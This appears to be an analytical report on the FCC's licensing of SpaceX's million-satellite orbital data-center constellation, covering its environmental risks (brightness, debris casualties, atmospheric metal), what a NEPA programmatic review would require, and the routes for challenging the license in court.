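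A dimmed satellite still gives off heat. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* estimates that each satellite would emit about 100 kilowatts of infrared radiation, which could interfere with infrared telescopes even when the satellite is in the Earth's shadow. SpaceX acknowledges the problem. It says no widely accepted limits exist and that it is working with the National Science Foundation to develop some.

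### Wildlife and human health

The petitioners say that light from large constellations is harming wildlife, citing a 2023 review by Gaston and colleagues. But nearly all the evidence on how artificial light affects animals and people comes from lamps on the ground. Lit buildings attract migrating birds, for example, and bright evening light can delay sleep. Satellites are much fainter than a streetlamp outside a window.

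If 100,000 satellites of magnitude 3 were above the horizon at once, together they would give about a twentieth as much light as a full moon. At magnitude 7, they would give about one eight-hundredth as much. Animals and people have always lived with moonlight, so it is hard to argue that this much extra light would disturb human sleep.

The better argument is that the pattern of the lights, thousands of bright moving points, might confuse birds that steer by the stars. That is plausible, but studies of streetlamps can't show whether it would happen. SpaceX replies that its measures to dim the satellites will address any effects on wildlife and sleep. They probably would if the satellites dimmed to the company's target of magnitude 7, so this concern also depends on whether SpaceX reaches that target.

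Research on how ground lighting affects people and animals would be more relevant to Reflect Orbital's mirrors, because the company wants to light up areas about five kilometers across. Hainaut estimated that 5,000 of the mirrors would brighten the sky over an observatory by 20 to 30 percent, even if none pointed at it. The best observatory sites have less than 1 percent light pollution.

### Falling debris

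The number of people that falling satellites would be expected to kill or injure each year depends on four things:

*casualties per year = (satellites ÷ lifetime in years) × share that reenter × risk per reentry*

If each satellite lasted five years, a million satellites would leave 200,000 to dispose of each year, or nearly 550 a day. The Debrief reports that at most four Starlink satellites a day come down now. If all 200,000 reentered and each posed the maximum casualty risk the FCC allows, 1 in 10,000, the expected number of casualties worldwide would be 20 a year.

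This is a calculation of what the FCC's limit would allow, not a forecast. Other assumptions about the satellites give very different answers:

| What happens to each of the 200,000 satellites | Expected casualties a year |
|---|---|
| It just meets the FCC's limit of 1 in 10,000 | 20 |
| It drops three 300-gram pieces, as the FAA's consultants assumed for Starlink | About 13 |
| It carries the risk of the first Starlink satellites, 1 in 20,000 | 10 |
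| It drops the smallest piece that could kill someone | About 1.4 |
| It burns up completely | 0 |

The last estimate above zero comes from a study by Wright and colleagues (2026), which David describes in *Satellite megaconstellations continue to grow. Could their debris fall on us?* They considered 11 planned constellations with a total of 73,369 satellites and found a 40 percent chance of casualties if the smallest lethal piece of every satellite reached the ground. That works out to about 0.000007 casualties per satellite, or 1.4 a year for 200,000 satellites in similar orbits.

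The estimate of 13 is based on the FAA's *Risk Associated with Reentry Disposal of Satellites from Proposed Large Constellations* (2023), a report to Congress that assumed companies would build 12 proposed constellations by 2035. If debris from Starlink survived reentry, about 28,000 dangerous fragments would reach the ground or the airspace each year, enough to kill or injure one person every two years. The FAA put the annual chance of a fragment bringing down an airliner at 0.07 percent. With three fragments from each of 200,000 satellites, that chance would rise to about 1.5 percent.

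Starlink accounted for more than 85 percent of the FAA's total. SpaceX called the report "preposterous, unjustified and inaccurate" (The Week, *Yes, satellites could fall from the sky*) and said that its satellites burn up completely. Wattles (2023) reported in *SpaceX fires back at FAA report* that the company asked for a correction. The FAA had written that the increase in risk would be minimal if no Starlink debris survived, and had suggested finding out for certain whether any would.

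*Report on Mega-Constellations to the Government of Canada* (2021) calculated that the first Starlink design would have had a 45 percent chance of causing at least one casualty every five years, even though each satellite was well within the limit. SpaceX then reduced the danger by changing the design so that the satellites would burn up.

It may be harder to make a data center burn up completely on reentry. Aluminum melts easily, but fuel tanks and the spinning wheels that turn a satellite often contain titanium or steel, which can survive. Astronomy's *Falling space debris poses an escalating risk* (2026) reports that in many cases satellites are not burning up as predicted. Wright and colleagues want regulators to have companies' claims of complete burn-up independently checked. With 200,000 reentries a year, if even one satellite in a hundred failed to burn up as planned, there would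 be 2,000 such failures a year.

SpaceX could also cut the casualty figure from 20 a year to 10 by moving half of its old satellites into higher orbits instead of bringing them down. But those satellites would stay in space as potential debris. Steering satellites toward an empty stretch of ocean would protect people on the ground without leaving anything in orbit.

Satellites that burn up completely leave more metal in the air, so an environmental review that considered only casualties could favor designs that do more harm to the atmosphere.

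The risk within the United States is a small part of the total. About half of the satellites in SpaceX's representative plan would never pass north of 30.5 degrees, so their debris could hit Hawaii, southern Texas or Florida but not most of the country. The rest would pass over every state. The overall danger from falling spacecraft is still very low but growing quickly, according to Pardini and Anselmo (2026), who study reentries at Italy's National Research Council. A constellation of a million satellites would foreseeably add to the danger. How much it would add depends on how completely the satellites burn up, and the public has only the companies' claims about that.

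### Starting small

SpaceX's most general answer to the scientific objections is a promise to start with far fewer than a million satellites. It says it would check the models against the results and make any necessary changes before expanding. Starcloud offered something similar, along with more transparency and conditions on its license, when critics complained that its application was vague.

Starting with a small number of satellites makes sense when so much is uncertain. It would work best for brightness, because astronomers can measure a satellite's magnitude soon after launch and SpaceX could fix the design before building many more. How useful this is depends on how small the first deployment is. Jangid and colleagues repeated their simulation with a tenth of the satellites and found that the Rubin telescope would still lose about 2.3 percent of its pixels near twilight, and 87 percent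 in the worst image. A tenth of the constellation is about 100,000 satellites, which is the maximum Hainaut suggests for the whole world.

The approach is less reliable for the atmosphere. A satellite launched in 2028 with a five-year life would burn up around 2033, and its metal could take longer to reach the stratosphere. If SpaceX kept launching in the meantime, it would put several more years' worth of satellites into orbit before scientists could measure the effects of the first group. It could avoid this by pausing launches or by bringing some satellites down early as a test. SpaceX has promised "novel experiments" on reentry but has not said it would stop launching until the results were available.

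### Land, water and power saved on the ground

SpaceX also argues that orbital data centers would spare land, water and grid power on Earth. It calls them the most sustainable way to meet the demand for AI and says it has studied the question extensively. In its March filing, SpaceX makes this case without giving figures for the land, water or electricity the system would save.

The benefits could be large. Jangid and colleagues assumed that each satellite would need 400 kilowatts, so a million of them would use 400 gigawatts, nearly as much as the average electricity consumption of the United States. Generating that much power on the ground would do a lot of environmental damage if much of it came from fossil fuels.

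Orbital data centers would save resources on Earth only if companies would otherwise have built the same data centers on the ground. They might have built far fewer, because of the same power shortages and local opposition that are pushing them toward space. In that case, most of the constellation would add computing and environmental effects while replacing little on Earth. SpaceX would also have to subtract from any saving the energy and materials needed to build and launch 200,000 satellites a year.

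## What a programmatic review would have to contain

A programmatic review would have to test SpaceX's claim that orbital data centers spare land, water and power on the ground. Since 2023, NEPA has required agencies to analyze any environmental harm from rejecting a proposal, as well as from approving it. The FCC would therefore have to estimate what companies would build on the ground if they could not build in orbit.

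Under its September 2026 order, the FCC does not have to write a programmatic review. If a court or a later commission brought satellites back under NEPA, the agency would have fairly detailed instructions in the act, though some are hard to apply to orbital data centers.

### Who would write it

When several agencies are involved in a project, they choose a lead agency by letter or memorandum. They must consider the extent and length of each agency's involvement, which of them can approve or reject the project, what each knows about the project's environmental effects, and the order in which they act. The FCC is the obvious choice on most of these factors, since it licenses the whole constellation and its rules apply until the last satellite is gone. It is weakest on expertise, because it has never prepared an impact statement and radio licensing gives it little experience with ozone chemistry.

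To fill that gap, the lead agency can bring in "cooperating agencies" that have legal authority over an effect or special knowledge of it. The petitioners' list of agencies, which isn't meant to be complete, omits some that the FCC would badly need: the National Science Foundation, which funds telescopes; the National Park Service, which looks after dark skies in the parks; and the Fish and Wildlife Service, which has expertise on endangered birds.

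If the FCC and the FAA each tried to leave the review to the other, anyone substantially affected could ask them in writing to name a lead agency. After 45 days without an agreement, that person could ask the Council on Environmental Quality to choose one.

SpaceX (2026) told the FCC in March that an FCC review would be redundant because the FAA, NASA and the military already review its activities. NEPA partly addresses this objection, because agencies are supposed to use a single document where practicable, and the FCC could include the other agencies' existing work in it. But no agency has studied what happens to the air when 200,000 satellites a year burn up, so the FCC would have nothing to include on that question.

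The companies could also write the statement themselves under the FCC's supervision, as long as the FCC evaluated it independently and took responsibility for the contents. That could work for one applicant but would be awkward for four, since they compete with one another and usually keep their designs secret. SpaceX has already attacked Blue Origin's application as inconsistent.

### Purpose, baseline and alternatives

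The lead agency opens the process with a notice of intent, in which it must ask the public for comments on alternatives and effects, and for any relevant studies. The act requires no other round of public comment, though the council's rescinded regulations also called for comments on a draft statement.

Each statement needs a brief account of the project's purpose and need. The agency only has to consider alternatives that meet that purpose and are technically and economically feasible, so the wording affects which ones it must study. If the FCC wrote that the purpose was to put hundreds of gigawatts of computing into orbit, a trial with 300 satellites would not meet it, and the FCC could dismiss the trial in a sentence. If the purpose was to find out whether orbital computing can meet some of the demand for AI, the trial would be one of the best options. Courts would probably accept either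 version if the FCC explained it.

The FCC would then need a baseline, which is the state of the environment without the new satellites. The number of satellites in orbit has roughly doubled in five years, so a baseline measured at the start of a two-year study could be out of date by the end. The FCC would also have to decide whether the baseline should include SpaceX's licensed but unlaunched satellites. Including them would make the other three constellations look small by comparison.

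DarkSky International, Environment America, and Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility want the FCC to consider three kinds of change in addition to the no-action alternative.

The petitioners suggest a small trial of anywhere from a handful of satellites to several hundred. They complain that no applicant has shown that it needs tens of thousands, let alone a million. The FCC could license a trial, as it did in July when it approved a single satellite for Reflect Orbital, with conditions.

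**Other orbits.** The FCC approves orbits, so it can restrict them, but deciding which orbits are better is harder. Lower satellites pass into the Earth's shadow sooner after dusk, and dead ones fall out of orbit faster. But lower satellites get less continuous sunlight, and low orbits are already busy. SpaceX says it wants "largely unused orbital altitudes", according to Scientific American. If a review led the FCC to require all operators to use lower orbits to protect astronomy, the risk of collisions could increase.

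The FCC could compare satellites with different shapes, materials or orientations. It would have trouble ordering a company to build one of them, because it says it does not control satellite design. Its debris rules do give it some influence over materials.

### The missing data

To predict a constellation's effects, the FCC would need to know at least the satellites' mass, materials, apparent brightness and disposal plans. The applications give little of this information.

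Besides complaining about the lack of disposal figures, NASA said in its March 4 comments that it was "unclear" whether SpaceX's plans could work for a million satellites, and that the company's promises on debris "cannot be considered viable". On April 14, NASA told the FCC that Starcloud had not supplied enough information to calculate the risk of collisions. On April 30, it pointed out that Blue Origin's application had no debris mitigation plan.

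SpaceX's *Technical Information to Supplement Schedule S* includes a debris plan but leaves many choices open. SpaceX would send some old satellites into the atmosphere, some into higher Earth orbits and some into orbits around the sun. The plan doesn't specify how many would go to each, and the altitudes of the disposal orbits "have not been selected". *SpaceX's orbital data centers would create a new category of e-waste* uses a later SpaceX filing, made on May 29, in its discussion of disposal, so some of these numbers may now be available.

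The plan also leaves the risk from falling debris unsettled. SpaceX says that either no piece of a satellite will hit the ground with more than 15 joules of energy, or it will show that the casualty risk from each satellite is below 1 in 10,000. Either would satisfy the FCC's rules, but the difference matters for an environmental review. The first option would mean almost no casualties, while the second would allow as many as 20 a year if all 200,000 satellites retired each year fell back to Earth.

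Satellite mass matters just as much for the atmosphere. Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX vaporizes 260 Starlink satellites in six months using Earth's atmosphere* mentions 2,700-pound (about 1,225-kilogram) data centers in its headline. At that weight, 200,000 reentries a year would bring down about 245,000 metric tons, compared with 52,000 if the satellites weighed as much as early Starlinks. The FCC can't say much about the effect on ozone while the amount of metal is uncertain by a factor of nearly five.

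The other applications have similar gaps. The American Astronomical Society (2026) calculated in April that Starcloud would have to bring down about 17,600 satellites a year, and complained that the company had submitted no environmental assessment of doing so. The FCC's rules, however, had not required one.

Most of this information can be gathered without new science. The companies know, or will decide, what their satellites weigh and contain, and the FCC can ask them. If trade secrets are a problem, it could publish the total amount of each metal without revealing the design of any part. If a company has not yet chosen a design, the FCC could study a range of weights, or wait. NEPA defines a "proposal" as something whose effects the agency can "meaningfully evaluate". The FCC might reasonably decide that an application for a million satellites that haven't been designed doesn't yet meet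 that definition, but it would then have a hard time explaining why it could license them.

### Short use, long storage

A statement must also compare short-term uses of the environment with its long-term productivity. Agencies often treat this comparison as a formality, but it matters here. A data-center satellite might work for five years. If SpaceX then moved it to a disposal orbit above 2,000 kilometers, it would stay above that altitude for more than 200 years under the company's own standard.

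Old satellites moved up to the orbits SpaceX is considering wouldn't have to pass back through the crowded lower altitudes, and they would leave no metal in the atmosphere. The company also suggests that someone might one day recycle the stored hardware. A reviewer would have to weigh these benefits against the risk of leaving a growing belt of dead satellites to later generations.

The last required topic is any "irreversible and irretrievable" commitment of resources. Congress narrowed this in 2023 to federal resources, so the FCC could probably leave out the metals in a private company's satellites, even if the satellites end up orbiting the sun.

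### Conditions the FCC could impose

The petitioners also want the review to examine measures for reducing the harm. NEPA gives the FCC no new powers to impose them, so its authority for each measure would have to come from the Communications Act.

| Measure | Could the FCC impose it? | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites no brighter than magnitude 7 | Doubtful as a direct order, but it could make a company's own promise a license condition | Large solar panels and radiators may make the target hard to reach |
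| Disposal within two years of the end of a mission | Yes; the present five-year limit is its own rule | The same amount of metal still burns up |
| Licensing in tranches | Yes; it has done this with Starlink | Effects on the atmosphere appear years after launch |
| Limits on stray radio emissions from onboard computers | Probably, since radio is its main field | Protects radio astronomy but not the night sky or the air |
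| Bonds or insurance against collisions | Possibly, if it tied them to protecting satellite service | Pays for damage but may not prevent it |
| Funded plans for capturing old satellites and guiding them down | Possibly, for the same reason | Companies would have to do it on an enormous scale |

Licensing in tranches is the most promising of these measures, and the FCC has already done it without a NEPA review. In January 2026, it allowed SpaceX another 7,500 second-generation Starlink satellites, for a total of 15,000. It put off a decision on the other 14,988, which were intended for orbits above 600 kilometers (SatNews, 2026). The FCC considered the satellites largely unproven in orbit and wanted performance data before allowing more, according to Outlook Business' *FCC Clears 7,500 more Starlink Gen2 Satellites, SpaceX Given Deployment Deadlines*.

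The petitioners would go further and make each new tranche depend on a review of the environmental effects of the satellites already launched. This, like SpaceX's promise to start small, would work better for assessing brightness than atmospheric effects, unless the FCC required a company to bring some satellites down early.

In an April 2026 license for AST & Science, another satellite company, the FCC wrote that efforts to reduce light pollution weigh in the public interest. If the FCC can count those efforts in a company's favor, it can presumably hold the company to them. Ordering an unwilling company to dim its satellites would be a much bigger legal step.

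### How long it would take

Congress gives an agency one year for an environmental assessment and two years for an impact statement. The period normally starts when the agency decides the document is necessary or publishes its notice of intent, whichever comes first. The agency can extend the deadline after consulting the applicant, but only by as much time as it needs to finish. If it misses the deadline, the applicant can go to court, and the judge sets a new one, normally no more than 90 days after the court's order.

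Before these deadlines existed, an impact statement took 4.5 years on average, according to a Council on Environmental Quality analysis cited by the R Street Institute (2021), a think tank that favors limited government. Reviews of space programs can be faster. NASA's programmatic review of its plan to bring rock samples back from Mars, one of the petitioners' examples, took about 14 months, from April 2022 to June 2023. It covered landing the samples in the Utah desert and left the laboratory that would receive them for a later study. But NASA was reviewing a single mission of its own, while the FCC would be reviewing four private systems with unfinished designs.

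The limit of 150 pages, or 300 for an extraordinarily complex action, leaves little room to cover four constellations. But citations and appendices don't count toward it, so most of the atmospheric modeling could go in an appendix.

Since July 2025, companies have been able to pay for a faster review. The fee is 125 percent of the expected cost of preparing the document, or of supervising the work if the company prepares it. The agency must then finish an assessment within 180 days of payment, or an impact statement within a year of its notice of intent. The FCC wrote in its September draft that it would deal with this option later. The provision is written for one sponsor with one project, and it isn't clear who would pay for a joint review of four competitors.

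The FCC took almost ten months to approve SpaceX's application, without any environmental review. If the FCC had published a notice of intent in February and SpaceX had paid the fee, a full impact statement on the system would have been due about three months after the FCC granted the license.

### Using the review again

Much of the value of a programmatic review is that an agency can rely on its analysis when later reviewing related projects, provided the original document was open to challenge in court. The agency can do this for five years unless substantial new circumstances or information affect the analysis. After that, it must first check that the analysis and its assumptions still hold.

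If the FCC had started a programmatic review in July 2026 and finished it in two years, it could have used the analysis for five years, until mid-2033, without rechecking it. The FCC gave SpaceX until November 2033 to put its first unit in orbit and until November 2040 to complete the constellation (Neenan 2026, *FCC Approves SpaceX to Launch 1 Million Orbital Data Centers*). If SpaceX waited until the first deadline, the five-year period would end before it launched anything. Satellites launched sooner would produce the kind of new information that can force an earlier update.

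The FCC could plan for this by dividing the review by "stage of technological development", which the Department of Veterans Affairs' NEPA rules list as one way to organize a programmatic review. An initial statement could cover trial satellites and set out the measurements the FCC would need before considering full constellations. Later statements could then be short.

The FCC would also need a policy for companies that apply while the study is under way. The Council on Environmental Quality devoted a section to this problem in its guidance on programmatic reviews (CEQ 2014), which it has since withdrawn. The petitioners want the FCC to license nobody until the study is finished. A milder option is to allow small trials in the meantime, which would also supply some of the missing data.

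### Would it be worth the wait?

The most obvious drawback is delay. A two-year delay would matter to Cowboy Space, which hopes to launch in 2028, and even more to a young company that needs a license to raise money. It would matter less to SpaceX if the company meant to use close to the full seven years it has been given, though it presumably hopes to start much earlier. Morgan Lewis expects that a review requirement could also affect in-orbit manufacturing and satellite servicing, where companies would have to rethink when they apply and what environmental evidence they submit.

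Critics of NEPA review also warn that companies would get their licenses abroad. That would be difficult for the four applicants, because even with a foreign license they would need the FCC's permission to use radio links to customers in the United States. SpaceX and Blue Origin also launch their own rockets from American soil.

The stronger version of the objection is that foreign competitors could launch while American companies waited. The petitioners reply that the FCC can include foreign satellites in its study and coordinate with other governments. That would improve the study, but it would not stop a Chinese company from occupying the best orbits first. How much this matters depends on whether anyone abroad is close to building orbital data centers on a large scale, and the petitioners give no evidence either way.

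A review can be useful even if the models are too uncertain to give an exact forecast, which is another objection to doing one. For ozone, the models may well be too uncertain to settle anything, and two years of desk research would not change that. But if even the most favorable model showed serious warming of the stratosphere from 245,000 metric tons of metal a year, the FCC would have a reason to start with fewer satellites. The companies would have a good answer to their critics if there were almost no warming even in the worst model. If the results fell somewhere in between, the review could at least identify the measurements that would narrow the range.

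Finally, the FCC could do everything that NEPA requires and still license all the satellites. In *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), the Supreme Court considered a Forest Service permit for a ski resort in Washington State that threatened a herd of mule deer. It said that the agency could have approved the resort even if it expected to lose the entire herd, provided that it had followed NEPA's procedures. The petitioners cite the decision because it requires an environmental impact statement to discuss ways of reducing harm. But the Court also held that NEPA does not require an agency to have a complete plan for reducing harm or to carry one out.

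The petitioners' best reply is that the FCC must still explain why a license serves the public interest, which is harder when a government study has described the damage. A review would also make the weight and composition of the satellites public before most were launched, so that outside scientists could check the predictions.

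## The November 2026 license and the routes to challenge it

The FCC's staff, not its commissioners, licensed SpaceX's constellation on November 25, 2026. The "DA" in the order's number, DA 26-1273, indicates an action taken under delegated authority. Opponents must ask the commissioners to review a staff decision before they can challenge it in court.

### What SpaceX may do

The license covers up to one million satellites in six approved combinations of altitude and inclination. SpaceX may use two radio frequency bands, but only for backup and emergency control of the satellites, according to CircleID's *FCC Authorizes SpaceX’s Million-Satellite Orbital Data Center Constellation*. SpaceX can't claim protection from other operators' interference, and it must stop any transmission that causes documented harmful interference.

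SpaceX must have one satellite operating by November 25, 2033, 100,000 by the same date in 2035, 500,000 by 2038 and the whole constellation by 2040. The schedule is generous, since operators in low orbit ordinarily have six years to deploy half of their satellites and nine to deploy them all, while SpaceX has twelve and fourteen. If SpaceX only just met the 2038 deadline, it would still have to add another 500,000 satellites in two years, or nearly 700 a day, not counting replacements.

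The license lasts 15 years from the day SpaceX certifies that its first satellite works. If that happened in 2028, the license would run out in 2043, three years after the deadline for completing the constellation. SpaceX would then need a renewal, which opponents could contest.

The FCC granted only part of the application. It deferred SpaceX's request for an exemption that would let it dispose of certain satellites without bringing them back through the atmosphere. Until the FCC grants that request, SpaceX has to plan on burning those satellites up, the disposal method that leaves the most metal in the air. SpaceX must also report to the FCC twice a year.

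EconoTimes' *FCC Conditionally Approves SpaceX Plan for Up to 1 Million Orbital Compute* (2026) describes conditions on radio use and deployment but none on brightness. The license may still limit brightness indirectly if it requires SpaceX to keep the commitments in its application, as the FCC required of Reflect Orbital when it licensed that company's mirror satellite in July. SpaceX's promises to work with astronomers could then be binding, but its magnitude 7 target probably would not be, because SpaceX called it a goal.

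### How the FCC dealt with NEPA

The FCC said that any effects on the environment or astronomy are outside its jurisdiction, according to *FCC Approves Elon Musk's One Million Orbital Data Centers*. This could mean the FCC has no legal authority over those effects, or that they occur outside US territory. It is also unclear from the statement whether the FCC relied on the 1986 categorical exclusion, the September 2026 order, or both.

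The difference would matter in court because, under *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), a court can uphold an agency's decision only for the reasons the agency gave when it made it. If the FCC relied on jurisdiction alone and a court rejected that reason, the FCC's lawyers could not save the license by arguing that a million satellites would do no significant harm. The agency would have to go back and make that finding, with evidence. If the FCC had already made the finding as a fallback, opponents would have to defeat both reasons.

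By granting the license, the FCC effectively refused the July petition's demand for a pause as it applied to SpaceX's system. EconoTimes lists Viasat, the American Astronomical Society and Amazon's satellite subsidiary as opponents recorded in the order, but not the three petitioners. The FCC could dismiss their filing as a late petition to deny, but lateness is not a reason to deny their general request for a study. The Administrative Procedure Act requires an agency that denies such a request to give prompt notice and briefly explain why.

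The petition could still affect the applications from Starcloud, Blue Origin and Cowboy Space. As of late November, the FCC had approved only SpaceX's orbital data-center proposal and was still reviewing others. Opponents could also challenge each new license.

### Reactions to the license

FCC Chairman Brendan Carr called the approval "a bold new frontier" and presented it as a way to keep the United States ahead in AI. Elon Musk, who leads SpaceX, wrote that the constellation would be a "great asset to America and the world."

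The American Astronomical Society said it was "disheartened and dismayed" and that the decision would undermine decades of federal investment in telescopes. Tim Whitehouse of PEER again used the word "reckless". Common Dreams reported that Jan Hasselman of Earthjustice accused the FCC of ignoring the law and trying to hide it "with a holiday filing". NPR's *FCC says SpaceX can deploy 1 million satellites for data centers* (2026) found skepticism as well as alarm among scientists.

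### The Reflect Orbital case

The closest parallel is the license for Earendil-1, Reflect Orbital's test satellite. The Space Bureau explained its treatment of NEPA at length in the FCC's *Order and Authorization* (2026) of July 9.

More than 1,800 people had written to the FCC about the satellite, about two thirds of them using templates. The American Astronomical Society filed a petition to deny. Other groups argued that artificial light disrupts migration, reproduction and sleep and asked for an environmental review. DarkSky wanted the FCC to consider the satellite as the first step toward a much larger constellation. The Royal Astronomical Society argued that even one mirror would do significant harm. Reflect Orbital replied that the FCC's rules exclude satellites from review and that NEPA does not apply in space.

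The Bureau answered mainly that the 1986 exclusion covered the license. It defined its action narrowly, as permission to operate a radio station on certain frequencies, and cited *Seven County* for the principle that NEPA is about the "proposed action". It considered the mirror "too attenuated" from that permission to be part of the review.

The Bureau reasoned the same way about the Communications Act. It wrote that the FCC reviews a spacecraft's radio and its plan for avoiding debris, but that this review does not give the agency authority over everything the spacecraft does. It cited court decisions holding that the public-interest standard alone does not give the FCC new powers, and said that new duties for a whole industry should normally come from a rulemaking, not from conditions on one license. Two months later, however, the FCC's draft order rejected DarkSky's request for a rule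 on reflective satellites.

The weak point in this reasoning is that Reflect Orbital could not aim the light without the transmissions the FCC was licensing, which makes it hard to call the light a remote consequence of them. The Bureau itself wrote that the company would use its radio links to control the spacecraft, "including to steer its solar reflector".

The Bureau also found that the objections would fail even if it had authority to review the mirror. It treated them as petitions under rule 1.1307(c) and found that nobody had specifically shown that one satellite might have a significant effect. Opponents had cited studies of artificial light in general, or had based their fears on the tens of thousands of mirrors the company hopes to launch later. The Bureau refused to consider the later mirrors because Reflect Orbital had not applied for them. Like the FCC in the Starlink cases,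 it left open whether NEPA applies to activities that take place entirely in space.

On August 6, the three petitioners and the American Bird Conservancy asked the commissioners to reverse the decision. They have a good argument against the Bureau's narrow definition of its action. The Bureau's fallback argument will be harder to overcome, because Earendil-1 is a single satellite with a two-year license, and its light would fall on a limited area at any one time.

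### Does the same reasoning fit SpaceX?

The fallback would work much less well for a million satellites. In July the Bureau told critics that concerns about a large constellation were hypothetical and that they could comment if the company applied for one. SpaceX has applied for one. The FCC could still find the effects insignificant, but it would need evidence about that many satellites.

The argument about authority is easier to reuse because computers in orbit, like a mirror, are not part of the radio. Solar panels are a closer case because the Communications Act defines radio transmission to include the equipment "incidental to" it, and a satellite's panels power its transmitter. But SpaceX's panels would be so large mainly because of the computers, so the FCC could argue that most of the light they reflect has nothing to do with radio.

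Reentry is the effect that the FCC would find hardest to argue is outside its authority. The Bureau wrote in July that its license covered the "orbital debris mitigation plan" as well as the radio. If SpaceX plans to burn up old satellites and the FCC approves that plan, the metal left in the atmosphere results directly from something the FCC reviewed. The agency could answer that it checks such plans only for collisions, reliable disposal and danger to people, and that Congress never gave it authority over atmospheric chemistry.

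The Bureau also acknowledged that the debris rules did not limit a constellation's combined risk of collisions or casualties. In 2020 the FCC asked for comments on how to handle the combined collision risk, but it had not adopted a rule by July 2026. Opponents of SpaceX's license can therefore say that neither NEPA nor the debris rules made the FCC examine the combined risk. That is a good argument for changing the rules, but it does not prove that the FCC broke them.

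### The routes and their deadlines

Opponents can challenge the license, the September rules, or both.

| Route | Who decides | Deadline | What a win could bring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application for review of the license | The FCC's commissioners | 30 days after the staff decision; for SpaceX, December 28, 2026 | A new decision, perhaps with a study or more conditions |
| Appeal of the license | The D.C. Circuit | 30 days after public notice of the commissioners' ruling | The license goes back to the FCC, and the court may cancel it |
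| Petition against the September rules | The D.C. Circuit, or the appeals court where a challenger is based | 60 days after publication in the Federal Register | Satellite licensing could come back under NEPA |

The thirtieth day after the SpaceX decision is Christmas, so the deadline moves to the following Monday. Opponents could instead ask the Space Bureau to reconsider, which might make sense if they had new measurements. But the Communications Act requires them to apply to the commissioners before they can appeal a staff decision in court. The Starlink cases went straight to the D.C. Circuit because the commissioners had made those decisions themselves.

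An application for review can rely only on arguments that the staff had a chance to consider. DarkSky and PEER objected to SpaceX's system in the spring, so they should have little trouble meeting this requirement. Anyone who did not take part then would have to explain why not. Formal defects can also weaken a filing. In the Reflect Orbital case, the Bureau downgraded filings from the Argentine and Spanish astronomical societies to informal objections because they lacked the required affidavits and proof of service.

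The commissioners have no general deadline for ruling on an application for review. They will probably deny one against SpaceX's license, since Carr has praised it and the commission has just voted to exempt satellites from NEPA. A long delay could hurt opponents more than a quick denial, because it would keep them out of court while the license remained in force. Opponents could ask the D.C. Circuit to order a decision, as the bird groups did in 2005, but courts usually give agencies a lot of time.

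Opponents could also ask for a stay, an order suspending the license while the case continued. They would have to show that they would probably win and would suffer irreparable harm without a stay. Such harm would be difficult to show while SpaceX had launched nothing and had seven years to launch its first satellite.

### Attacking the September rules

The commissioners adopted the NEPA rules themselves, so a challenger can go directly to an appeals court. The 60 days to file run from the rules' publication in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, not from the September 30 vote.

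Opponents who miss that deadline could still bring some challenges to the rules. In *Functional Music v. FCC* (1958), the D.C. Circuit let a company contest an FCC rule after the deadline because the agency had applied the rule to it. If the FCC relied on the exemption in licensing Starcloud, for example, opponents of the license could argue that the exemption violates NEPA. But they could not challenge how the FCC adopted the exemption, because the same court held in *JEM Broadcasting v. FCC* (1994) that challenges to the way an agency adopted a rule must come within the 60 days. The state attorneys general's objection that the FCC should have first published the text of the rule for comment is such a challenge.

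A successful challenge to the rules alone might not undo SpaceX's license. If nobody filed a timely application against the license, it would become final, and a later decision striking down the exemption would not automatically reopen it. A court could also send the license back because the FCC had explained its decision badly, without deciding whether the exemption was lawful.

### Who can sue

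DarkSky showed in the Starlink case that people who study or enjoy the night sky can have standing. The American Astronomical Society relied on the ruling in that case when it opposed Earendil-1, claiming professional, aesthetic and recreational harm to its members. Reflect Orbital disputed the society's standing. The Bureau did not decide the question because it had already rejected the society's arguments.

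Timing could be more of a problem for opponents than it was with Starlink, which already had satellites in orbit when DarkSky sued. Courts require a harm to be actual or imminent, and SpaceX could argue that nobody can be sure when a data-center satellite will cross a particular astronomer's field of view. Opponents could answer that the license already allows SpaceX to launch and that they have only 30 days to appeal once the commissioners rule. If a court made them wait until the satellites were in orbit, they would have no way to contest the license.

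Standing would be harder to get for harm to the atmosphere. A plaintiff would have to connect satellites burning up in the atmosphere to a personal injury, such as a greater risk of skin cancer from ozone loss, and scientists cannot yet estimate that risk with confidence. The petitioners might not need to show such an injury. If one member has standing because of light pollution, a group can argue that a full NEPA study would have examined the light, and a court that ordered the study would normally expect it to cover the other effects too.

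Amazon and Viasat could also appeal, mainly over interference and collisions. Viasat's loss in 2022 suggests that a competitor would have trouble raising NEPA.

### How much a court would defer

In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court overturned *Chevron* (1984), which had required judges to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. Judges now have to decide for themselves what the law means, though they can still give weight to an agency's view if it is well reasoned and long held.

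This helps the petitioners most on the extraterritorial exclusion, though the FCC would have struggled to get deference on the exclusion's meaning even before 2024. The D.C. Circuit wrote in *Grand Canyon Trust v. FAA* (2002) that it owed the FAA no deference on NEPA's meaning because the act applies to all federal agencies and the FAA is not in charge of it.

The Space Bureau instead cited *Loper Bright* to support its view that the FCC has no authority over a solar reflector. Under that decision, the FCC's own reading of the Communications Act can neither expand nor shrink its powers. A court would decide for itself whether the public-interest standard lets the FCC consider light from satellites, and could take into account that the FCC did so for Starlink.

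The FCC can still expect deference on whether its control over satellites is substantial, because the 2023 definition seems to let the agency decide that.

Courts defer most to an agency's factual findings and predictions. If the FCC had found, after weighing the studies, that the metal from SpaceX's satellites would not significantly affect the ozone layer, a judge would be very reluctant to disagree. The FCC gives up some of that protection if it says only that the atmosphere is outside its jurisdiction, because then it has made no scientific judgment for the court to defer to.

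### What a win would bring

A court that ruled for the petitioners would most likely send the decision back to the FCC, and would be much less likely to order a programmatic impact statement. The court did not order one in the 2008 bird case, and the FCC took more than three years to respond to that decision.

If the court struck down only the exemption for space operations, opponents could again petition for an assessment, but they would have to meet the stricter test in the same order. The FCC might then do a short assessment and find no significant effect, or accept a smaller first deployment from SpaceX to avoid a full statement.

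If challengers won under the Communications Act, the FCC might only have to explain better why the license served the public interest. It could do that without a NEPA study, and probably in less time than a study would take.

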